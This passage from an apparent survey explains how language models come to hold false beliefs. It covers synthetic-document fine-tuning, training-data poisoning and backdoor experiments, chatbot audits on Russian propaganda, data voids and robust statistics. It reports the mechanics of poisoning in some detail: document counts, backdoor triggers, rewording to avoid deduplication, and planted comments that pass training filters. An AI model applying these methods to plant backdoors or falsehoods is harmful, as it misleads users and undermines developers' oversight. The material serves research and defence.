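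Krestnikov describes the coherent-error experiments as a controlled version of what researchers had already observed in ordinary language models. In 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced TruthfulQA, a test of questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. They used the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that a model gives because they are likely in its training text. The largest models they tested were generally the least truthful. That result is weak evidence about current models, which developers train extensively after the initial stage of text prediction.

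### Implanting a false fact with invented documents

Safety researchers sometimes want a model to accept a false fact, for example to see how it would behave in a situation they cannot stage. One technique, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains the model on invented documents that take the fact for granted. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines how thoroughly this changes a model.

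The researchers first described a world in which the false fact was true, with supporting evidence and consequences. A language model then invented types of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, and wrote and revised about 40,000 documents of these types. The documents contained about 20 million tokens and typically cost $80 to generate. The researchers mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, on the mixture.

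A model can repeat a sentence without using it for anything else, so the study measured what it calls belief depth in three ways. The first set of tests checked whether the false fact affected related tasks. For example, after training on documents that said cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, a model might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. In the second set, the researchers challenged the fact by telling the model that its training had included something false, asking it to find errors in a text consistent with the fact, or having a second model argue against the fact for four turns. The third set used probes, which are simple classifiers meant to separate true statements from false ones using the model's internal activations.

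The researchers implanted 24 false facts of four kinds. They ran the strictest probe test on a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model that had learned 20 false facts and 20 true ones from invented documents.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Survived challenges? | Detected by the strictest probe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually | No |
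| Event covered by the original training data | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually | 2 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually | Yes |
| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | Yes |

Models trained on the blatant errors behaved inconsistently. One that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. Implanted claims of the other kinds influenced conclusions only distantly related to them, and models usually maintained these claims when given counterarguments. The claims also affected answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English.

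Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model up to 1,200 tokens to reason and prompted it to consider whether its knowledge was reliable. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but its answer was still 450°F. Models switched positions during their reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Recent models can calculate a posterior from stated likelihoods, but this ability does not help much if the model never treats its own training as doubtful evidence.

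Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that it is hard to establish what a language model believes, and that deliberately fine-tuning the model does not remove the difficulty. A model that acts on a false claim might accept it or might be playing along. If it acts on the claim across many tasks, playing along becomes less plausible but is not ruled out. A probe that separates implanted facts from real ones does not settle the question either, because it may be detecting a quirk of the invented documents, such as more frequent use of words for surprise than in ordinary web pages.

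### Which facts and documents have the most effect

The best predictor of how well training implanted a false fact was how plausible the fact was to the original model. Slocum and colleagues measured plausibility by giving the model multiple-choice questions before training and recording the probability it gave to the false answers. On most tests, this probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in success. This resembles the effect of a prior, but Churina and colleagues did not find the same pattern in their experiments, where simple and familiar facts shifted more than specialised ones.

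Models began to learn most facts after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, but blatant errors required more. For the more plausible facts, repeated training on a smaller set worked about as well as one pass through 40,000 documents. For one blatant error, however, cutting the number of distinct documents to 2,000 reduced the rate of false answers from 80% to 50%, even with the same amount of training.

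Training only on paraphrases of the original description was enough to change the model's answers to direct questions, but more varied documents made it much more likely to apply the false fact in tasks that did not mention it. A campaign that rewords its claims to keep them from being removed as duplicates may therefore also make the model more likely to apply those claims in other tasks.

Slocum and colleagues tested which qualities mattered most by starting with poor documents. These contradicted the invented world in places, supported the false fact only vaguely, and contained obvious gaps such as "[Name Here]". A language model then revised them with different goals. Making the documents consistent with the invented world and stating the false fact more directly each greatly strengthened the effect. Making them more realistic mattered much less.

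Apparent credibility also made little difference. The researchers attributed claims to well-known people and institutions in one set of documents, attributed them to believable fictional ones in another, and removed all names and affiliations in a third. The three sets had about the same effect. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the loss of apparent expertise may not have been the cause.

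This result may not carry over to the open web, because all the invented documents agreed and the model never had to choose between conflicting claims from a respected source and a dubious one. Its fine-tuning also included no examples showing which names were reliable, and other work suggests that models can learn to use markers of reliability during training. The experiment does show that documents don't need credible names to change a model's answers. These 40,000 did so even though they all came from one invented description, much as the guidebooks' date came from one clerk's mistake.

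Across three families of open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models accepted the implanted facts at least as readily as smaller ones. The strongest model in the study, GPT-4.1, also accepted them, although the researchers had to train it on invented conversations instead of documents. Telling models about the technique, either in earlier training or in the prompt, had no effect. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and Slocum and colleagues note that later training might teach models to examine their own beliefs more critically.

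### Documents labelled as false

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a warning could keep language models from believing invented documents. They put a notice at the top of each document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, the notice also listed the untrue parts. Both notices weakened the models' belief in blatant falsehoods but had little or no effect on their belief in more plausible ones. A more conspicuous notice, which called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", did no better.

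The models could interpret these notices. When the researchers asked them directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily identified the documents as false. Even without a notice, the original Llama model rated many of the invented documents as highly artificial, yet training on them still changed its answers.

Next-token training may explain this. After the notice, the rest of the document still treats the false fact as true, and the model reduces its loss by predicting those words. It could learn to predict them only after a notice, but the loss does not require it to keep the claim out of its other outputs. This explanation concerns documents that support a claim under a one-line warning, and does not imply that an article arguing against the claim throughout would implant it.

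Slocum and colleagues found one method that kept a model from adopting false facts. In each training conversation, an opening instruction listed the facts, said they were false, and told the model to pretend they were true. When the researchers removed the instruction, the model no longer acted as though the facts were true. The method worked less well with documents, where it fully blocked only the blatant errors. The researchers suggest that the model learned the falsehoods from the conversations as part of a role, so its usual answers did not change.

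### False facts that depend on the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to tie false facts to a context. Synthetic document fine-tuning normally requires training a new model for each set of facts. They instead trained one model on documents about many false facts, with the relevant fact in a marked field before each document. At test time, they put a new false fact in that field and tested whether the model treated it as its own knowledge.

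A response counted as a success if it acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source. On simple questions about unseen facts, the success rate of a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The model had learned to accept whatever appeared in that field, rather than only the facts it was trained on.

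The new model accepted the false facts less deeply than separate models for each fact did. It used them nearly as often in estimates and causal reasoning, except for events after its original training data ended, but it gave them up more readily when a user objected and often cited the prompt in practical tasks. A larger model, with 27 billion parameters, followed the facts about 90% of the time on simple questions, but it did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time. Further training against citing the prompt improved the smaller model's scores, though Sutradhar and Roger point out that it may have taught the model to stop mentioning the prompt without changing what it believed.

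Whether the model accepted false facts when the marked field was absent from the prompt depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. The researchers compared three rates, and all three made the model accept facts in the marked field to about the same degree. At the lowest rate, the model did not accept those facts without the field, but at the two higher rates it also accepted them in ordinary conversations.

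Sutradhar and Roger also asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including well-known fictions such as Hogwarts and names the researchers had made up. The models that were each trained on a single false fact became much worse at telling real things from fictional ones, while the model trained with the marked field kept most of this ability. No model became measurably less accurate on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the damage.

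## Planted falsehoods where little other text contradicts them

In most of the experiments on mixed corpora, the text included both true and false statements about the same question. Someone who plants text can avoid such contradiction by choosing a subject that the rest of the corpus hardly mentions. The extreme case is a phrase that appears nowhere else. A few hundred documents can train a language model to respond to such a phrase in a set way.

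### The number of poisoned documents

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage of the training data. Larger models train on more data, so a fixed percentage means more planted text, and attacks seemed less practical against larger models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, kept the number of poisoned documents fixed instead. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 6 to 260 billion tokens.

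The documents installed a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. In this case, the behaviour was producing gibberish. The backdoor worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size and amount of clean data tested, but it did not work with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion.

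Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other backdoors. One switched a model's output from English to German. Another, added during fine-tuning, made Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

For general damage to a model, the corrupted share of the training data is still a natural measure of the amount of poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction of the training tokens and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of that fraction. A standard argument predicts an exponent of two for small fractions, so that doubling the fraction quadruples the damage, but the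 measured exponents were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time. Unlike a rare trigger, which has no competing text, this kind of corruption competes with the whole clean corpus.

### A Bayesian illustration

A simple counting model shows why the size of the corpus might not matter. It is an illustration, not an account of how neural networks train. Suppose a learner wants to know how often gibberish follows a certain trigger. Its prior for this frequency, $\theta$, is a Beta(1, 99) distribution, which has a mean of 1% and carries as much weight as 100 earlier examples, one of them followed by gibberish. After $k$ examples with gibberish and $m$ without, the mean of the posterior is

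$$\mathbb{E}[\theta] = \frac{1+k}{100+k+m}$$

With 250 planted examples and none to the contrary, the mean rises from 1% to 251/350, or about 72%. Clean documents never contain the trigger, so they are equally probable under every value of $\theta$, and adding billions of them does not change the mean. The learner is also right about its corpus, in which gibberish follows the trigger every time.

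The same formula can describe a planted claim if $\theta$ is the share of statements on a subject that assert the claim. The number of contrary statements then grows with the corpus. The table uses 250 planted statements and invented numbers of contrary ones.

| Subject | Contrary statements | Mean | Contrary statements in a corpus 20 times larger | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare trigger | 0 | 72% | 0 | 72% |
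| Obscure claim | 5 | 71% | 100 | 56% |
| Well-covered claim | 1,000 | 19% | 20,000 | 1.2% |

The 72% depends heavily on the prior. A Beta(1, 9,999) prior, which makes the behaviour a hundred times rarer and has a hundred times the weight of the original, would give a mean of 2.4% after 250 examples. Under the original prior, the model also predicts a gradual change, with a mean of about 50% after 100 examples, but 100 documents failed to install a working backdoor in the experiments.

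Real networks also forget, unlike the counting learner. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, although that text contained no evidence about the trigger. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training. Neither the clean text nor the order of the examples would have changed the counting learner's response to the trigger.

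Evidence is mixed on whether poisoning has less effect on well-covered claims. Churina and colleagues found larger shifts on familiar facts, which seems to count against this prediction. However, they measured the change in the probability of the true answer, and familiar answers may have started with a higher probability, leaving more room for it to fall. Most of the contrary text was also in the models' earlier training data, so the new falsehoods did not compete with it directly.

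Implanting a false claim about the world probably takes more than 250 documents, since Slocum and colleagues typically needed thousands to do it by fine-tuning.

### Whether poisoning survives later training

Before releasing a model, developers train it further on example conversations and on people's preferences between answers. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the effects of poisoned pre-training data last through these stages, using models with up to 7 billion parameters and poisoning 0.1% of their data. Three of the four kinds of attack still had a measurable effect afterwards, including one that changed the models' stated beliefs. The fourth, which was meant to disable safety training, did not persist.

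Souly and colleagues call the overall evidence inconclusive. Zhang's larger models had trained on less text than is usual for their size. A 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were more likely to survive safety training in larger models, but the researchers had inserted those backdoors after the initial training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites the 250-document study as evidence that poison survives later training, but Souly and colleagues say they did not test realistic versions of that training.

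More recent results suggest that the effect of subtle poisoning fades. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the chosen company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The table shows the increase in this rate over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points.

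| Parameters | Poisoned share of tokens | Increase before instruction tuning | Increase after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At the lower share, the larger model shifted nearly four times as much before instruction tuning. It had trained on 20 times as much text, so the same percentage gave it 20 times as many poisoned tokens. This fits the finding that the number of poisoned documents matters, although larger models may also learn more from each example. Instruction tuning then removed most of the effect in the larger model but a smaller fraction in the other. Even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards, and the researchers used only one tuning recipe, so the trend may not continue.

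Graf and colleagues also estimated how much planted text would reach a training set by simulating reader comments on web pages. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments. Of the planted comments, 72% survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters of an open training pipeline. Multiplying these figures gives a rate of about 0.13% of pages. By comparison, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open corpus. The true rate may be lower, because many sites block automated comments, and other developers use different filters.

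Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. In the simulation, rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims. A falsehood in ordinary prose is therefore more likely to remain after rewriting than the strange text used in many backdoor experiments.

### False claims that need no trigger

Researchers have tested how planted falsehoods affect people's safety most often in medicine. In January 2025, Alber and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that replacing 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation made it more likely to produce harmful medical errors. The poisoned models still matched clean ones on standard medical tests, so a hospital could not have used those tests to detect the poisoning.

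Someone with access to a finished model would not need to poison its training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes an attack that inserts incorrect biomedical facts by altering 1.1% of a model's weights, without reducing its performance on other biomedical tasks. The researchers tested it on 1,025 facts. The attack requires control of the model, which someone who only posts text on the web does not have.

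A model that gives a planted answer may not use it in another task. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on 1,000 statements for each false fact, such as that Berlin is the capital of France. The models then assigned the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 96% to 100% of cases. In a guessing game, a simple program asked the models seven yes-or-no questions about groups of cities and used their answers to choose a country's capital from eight cards. The program chose the false capital in only 3% to 21% of games, 2 to 14 percentage points more often than after training on true statements.

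The planted facts nevertheless made the models worse at the game. The share of correct choices fell by 3 to 26 percentage points, because mixing answers that fit the true capital with answers that fit the false one could lead the program to a third city. Some facts that passed the direct test also led to wrong choices. Later training on true statements restored the correct direct answers but not the choices that depended on them.

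Tian and Rizoiu also studied a falsehood from real life. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. In fact, 183 people faced some form of legal action, and police had charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on the misleading posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text, and asked it to write about the fires.

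After training on the misleading posts, 15 of 36 answers stated that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Most of those 15 answers were to prompts that did not mention arson. The claim about arrests often appeared without the false number, 183, and misleading wording in the training text could produce it even when the text gave the correct number, 24. Checking a model only for the false number would therefore miss many of these answers. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the count ranged from 2 to 8 out of 12 across three training runs.

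### Data voids and live search

A data void is a question on which little text exists, so a few documents supply most of the evidence. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd described the problem in 2019 for search engines, where anyone who publishes on a neglected subject can dominate the results. Many chatbots now search the web while answering, so they have the same problem.

A planted page can affect a chatbot's answer through training or through live search. If the developer collected the page for training, it may have changed the model's weights, and removing its influence could require more training. If the chatbot found the page in a live search, the developer can fix the problem by changing how the chatbot chooses sources. An audit of answers alone often cannot distinguish the two. A working link to the page is good evidence of a search, but a false claim without a link could have come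 from either route or been made up by the model.

The timing of a false claim can also show whether an AI tool got it from training data or from search. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a fake video accusing James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. The video appeared on October 20, 2026, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods within two weeks. That is too soon for the video to have plausibly entered their training data, so they almost certainly found the claims by searching. A new story can also be a temporary data void, because the first reports appear before the corrections.

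### Audits of chatbots and Russian propaganda

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. The non-profit American Sunlight Project concluded in February 2025 that the network's main purpose was probably to influence AI models. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) calls this tactic "LLM grooming".

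In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of ten chatbots based on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33% of answers (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). According to Ridl, they debunked the stories in 48% and refused to answer in 18%, and 56 of the 450 answers linked to Pravda sites.

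Those links are evidence of live search, and Sadeghi and Blachez describe the network as infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* makes the stronger claim that the network's text entered the models' training data. The audit's figures do not establish this, but it is plausible because planted text can pass through training filters. The network's claims could also reach training data through Wikipedia, which AI developers commonly train on. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had regularly used Pravda sites as sources.

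The largest audit covers Latvia's parliamentary election of October 2026. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), written for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, analysed 18,263 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search service and Google's AI Overviews. The researchers asked the same 54 questions in three languages over ten weeks.

| Language | Answers citing a source that a hostile state owned or influenced | Answers citing a source that a hostile state owned |
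|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% | 17.8% |
| English | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Latvian | 4.0% | 1.4% |

These figures count citations, not false answers, and the answers the researchers could check were mostly accurate. For instance, Claude cited Russia's Central Election Commission for a description of Latvia's voting system, although Latvian official sources had the same information. The more common fault was failing to warn readers about the source. According to Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026), only 5.4% of the answers that cited the most frequently used hostile state media identified those outlets as such.

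Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources. Gemini cited hostile sources in 57.5% of its Russian answers and OpenAI's service in 16.8%, even though both could draw on the same web. Shortly before the election, Claude almost stopped citing two of the Russian outlets, which suggests a change to its search or filters. They did not fully investigate whether propaganda had entered the models' training data.

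In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index deliberately looked for data voids. It tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, both with live search, on claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted but mainstream outlets hardly covered. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of them and Mistral in 71%.

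The models did not always endorse the propaganda claims they repeated. When Claude repeated a claim, it also flagged or contradicted it 60% of the time and presented it as true 28% of the time. Mistral flagged or contradicted the claims it repeated 20% of the time and presented them as true 48% of the time. Across all answers, Claude presented the claim as true about a fifth of the time and Mistral about a third. The questions were chosen because reliable coverage was scarce, so these rates are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would meet propaganda.

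In July 2026, the British think tank Demos tested models from xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral on 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin. One claim was that Ukraine was using dead soldiers in meat products. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reported that 16.6% of answers endorsed the group's claims or treated them as a legitimate side of a debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without disclosing that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims.

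The models cited specific articles by the group, which suggests that they found the articles by searching. OpenAI replied that the study used a since-retired model that was never part of the public ChatGPT. A blog post, flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, objects that the study shows only that chatbots sometimes go along with leading questions, not that Russia designed the sites to influence AI. That is a fair criticism of the conclusion about Russia's intentions, but the answers are still evidence of a weakness, because people who have heard a rumour often ask leading questions about it.

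Other audits found Russian state sources in chatbots' answers. In *Talking points*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Almost a fifth of the answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) describes tests by Reporters Without Borders in which several chatbots summarised and quoted sanctioned outlets on request. Because the users had asked for the banned material, those tests measured access to it, not whether a chatbot would mistake propaganda for fact.

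### Grooming or data voids?

The main challenge to the grooming explanation is *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed audit by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025). They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Four of the 34 answers that cited one used it to support the falsehood.

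Their rate is far below NewsGuard's 33%. They argue that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts or its rules for classifying answers, chose obscure questions designed to evade safety filters, and counted some claims as repeated when the chatbot had flagged them as disinformation. The two audits also used different questions and chatbots, so the gap does not measure NewsGuard's error. In an informal test described by UTS (2025), ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's false stories and linked to fact-checkers.

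Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that if grooming had succeeded, chatbots would cite Pravda in answer to many kinds of question. Instead, 14 of the 34 citations followed NewsGuard's very specific prompts, and the other 20 followed prompts that the researchers had matched to niche Pravda stories. They concluded that chatbots cite the network when they find little else on a subject. They acknowledge that their sample was small and that they cannot rule out a campaign aimed at data voids, but they consider one unlikely because Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

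This pattern is weaker evidence than it seems for choosing between the two explanations, grooming and data voids. In the counting model, 250 planted statements prevail on an obscure subject and have little effect on a well-covered one, whatever their publisher intended. A network that floods every subject in the hope of influencing AI would therefore succeed mainly in data voids. Grooming is the publisher's aim, and a data void helps the publisher achieve it. NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Crovitz, also blames voids in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, and GDI argues that hostile states can create voids as well as exploit them.

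The Latvian results do not fully fit either explanation. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of citations to hostile sources, and those citations did not become more frequent before the election. Most citations to hostile sources led to openly Russian institutions and state media, or to outlets such as bb.lv, a Russian-language site in Latvia that the researchers judged to follow Kremlin narratives. Hostile sources also appeared most often in answers about well-documented subjects. When the researchers asked whether Latvia discriminates against Russian speakers, as many as 80% of answers cited such a source.

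A slant in the sources the assistants retrieve in Russian explains this better than a shortage of text does. A similar study of Sweden's 2026 election found hostile sources in 20.9% of Russian answers but only 0.1% of Swedish ones. The share was also below 1% in Arabic and Somali, so the problem was not common to all minority languages. A chatbot can retrieve one-sided sources in one language even when plenty of contrary evidence exists in another.

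None of this rules out an effect on training. Researchers could test for one directly by asking the same questions with search switched off and comparing models trained before and after the Pravda network began publishing. Graf and colleagues point out that languages with less text online may be easier to saturate, so the test should include languages other than English.

### Missing coverage as evidence

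One proposed remedy is to block known propaganda sites from a chatbot's searches. GDI tested this on Claude with a list of 191 sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it, but the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13 of the 34. The sample was too small to establish whether blocking helps, and other pages may have carried the same claims.

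A chatbot can also treat missing coverage as evidence. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. Some of the answers stated that Russia had. Another noted that the Institute for the Study of War, which tracks the front line, did not list Volnoye among the places Russia had recently captured. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defence and noted that every report it had found came from Russian state media citing the ministry.

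Suppose the ministry announces 90% of real captures and 10% of those that have not happened. Its announcement then multiplies the odds of a capture by 9, and copies in state media add no further evidence. Suppose an independent monitor also lists 90% of real captures but never lists a false one. If the monitor has not listed the village, the odds fall by a factor of 10, which slightly more than cancels the effect of the announcement.

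If the monitor lists only 20% of captures of villages this small, the lack of a listing multiplies the odds of a capture by 0.8, and the two pieces of evidence together still raise those odds about sevenfold. Missing coverage is therefore strong evidence against an event only when an independent source would probably have reported it. If no independent source follows a subject, a false announcement about it can go unchallenged even when nobody suppresses the truth.

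## Contamination models: assuming a fraction of the data is bad

A learner that trusts every record has no defence against a false announcement that no independent source contradicts. Since the 1960s, statisticians have studied methods that allow for some bad records. These methods assume that at most a fraction ε of the data, called the contamination rate, comes from an arbitrary or hostile process. Statisticians don't need to know which records are bad or what those records contain, but they do need an upper limit on ε, which is hard to justify for text about one particular question.

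### Huber's model and stronger adversaries

Peter Huber proposed the standard model in 1964. Each record comes from an honest distribution $P$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and from some other distribution $Q$ with probability $\varepsilon$:

$$P_{\text{observed}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,P + \varepsilon\,Q$$

$Q$ can be any distribution, so it could describe forged web pages, scanning errors or guidebooks that copied a clerk's typing mistake. The model therefore doesn't distinguish coordinated falsehood from innocent copying.

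The bad process in Huber's model adds records without seeing the honest ones, and it cannot remove any. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, use a stronger model, in which an adversary inspects all $n$ records, deletes up to $\varepsilon n$ of them and replaces them with arbitrary ones. This covers censorship as well as forgery and, according to *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024), mild misspecification.

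The difference matters even for a simple majority vote. Suppose honest sources are right 80% of the time. In Huber's model, bad records must make up more than 37.5% of the corpus to make the majority wrong, because at 37.5% correct statements from honest sources still make up half the corpus. An adversary who can choose which correct statements to replace needs only a little over 30%. Out of 1,000 honest statements, 800 are right, and replacing 300 of those with false ones produces a tie.

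### The breakdown point

Suppose eleven surveyors measure a bridge that is 200 metres long. Ten report 200, and one types 20,000 by mistake. The median of their reports is still 200 metres, but the mean is 2,000, and a larger typing error could have made it arbitrarily large.

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest fraction of the data that someone must replace to push the estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean of eleven measurements it is 1/11, and it approaches zero as the sample grows. For the median it is 6/11, which approaches one half. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, explain why one half is the limit for any estimator of location that moves with the data, meaning that if every measurement rises by 100 metres, so does the estimate. If half the measurements cluster around one length and half around another, such an estimator has no way to tell which half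 is original. (An estimator that ignored the data would never break down, but it would also never learn anything.)

An estimator can be badly wrong well before it breaks down. If the uncontaminated measurements follow a bell curve and all the contamination lies on one side, the median shifts by 0.14 standard deviations at a contamination rate of 10%, by 0.97 at 40% and by 2.06 at 49%.

Repeated values can also lower the breakdown point. Davies and Gather give a sample of eleven numbers in which 1.3 appears five times. The usual robust measure of spread is the median distance from the median. Changing one other number to 1.3 makes this measure zero, as if the numbers all agreed. Copied records produce such repeated values, so a few more copies could hide the disagreement that remains in a corpus.

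### Two worlds that no amount of data can separate

In Huber's model, some pairs of theories stay indistinguishable however many records arrive. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_2) = \sup_{B}\,|P_1(B)-P_2(B)|$$

Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, state the limit as follows. If the honest distributions in two possible worlds satisfy

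$$\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_2) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon},$$

then contamination can make the worlds look identical. The reason is that bad records in each world can supply whatever the other world's honest records have in excess. After the honest share has shrunk to $1-\varepsilon$, that excess amounts to $(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_2)$ of the corpus, and it fits into the contaminated part if it is no larger than $\varepsilon$. The two theories are then observationally equivalent.

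If honest sources assert a claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.6. This equals $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ when the contaminated fraction $\varepsilon$ is 37.5%. With that much contamination, exactly half the statements in the corpus assert the claim if it is true and all the planted statements deny it, or if it is false and all the planted statements assert it.

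Suppose that 55% of a corpus of 1,000 statements assert the claim. If the claim is true, honest sources should have asserted it about 80% of the time, so someone must have added denials. The smallest contamination rate that explains the shortfall solves $0.8(1-\varepsilon) = 0.55$, which gives 31%. About 688 statements would be honest, 550 of them assertions, and the other 312 would be planted denials. If the claim is false, someone must have added assertions. The smallest rate then solves $0.2(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon = 0.55$, which gives 44%, or about 438 planted assertions.

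If a learner assumes less than 31% contamination, neither theory can explain the corpus. This result is an improvement on the odds of 10<sup>60</sup> that the other learner reached from the same numbers, because it shows that something is wrong. If the learner assumes between 31% and 44% contamination, only the theory that the claim is true can explain the corpus. From 44% upwards, both theories can.

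Choosing the theory that needs the least contamination, much as a prior based on simplicity favours honest sources, can fail when a campaign plants enough text. In this example, the rule always agrees with the majority of statements, so a campaign for a false claim wins once it supplies more than 37.5% of the corpus. If it supplies 44%, for instance, explaining the corpus requires more contamination under the truth than under the falsehood.

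A Bayesian learner can put a prior on the contamination rate instead of fixing it. Suppose it starts with even odds on the claim, considers every rate up to some maximum equally likely, and has no idea what share of the bad records assert the claim. If the corpus keeps growing and 55% of its statements still assert the claim, the odds approach these limits:

| Highest contamination rate considered | Final odds that the claim is true |
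|---|---|
| 40% | Unlimited |
| 45% | 12.9 to 1 |
| 50% | 3.5 to 1 |
| 100% | 1.4 to 1 |

The corpus is the same in every row. The learner's confidence depends almost entirely on how much contamination it allowed for, and nothing in the corpus indicates which row to use. The learner could also keep a set of priors and report the range of answers they produce.

### Outliers in many dimensions

Most machine learning works with long lists of numbers, such as the thousands a language model might use to represent a document. To estimate the average of many such lists, one could take the median of each number separately. Each median would be off by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, but the errors can add up to a distance proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the list. John Tukey proposed a generalisation of the median that avoids this growth, but it is infeasible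 to compute for long lists.

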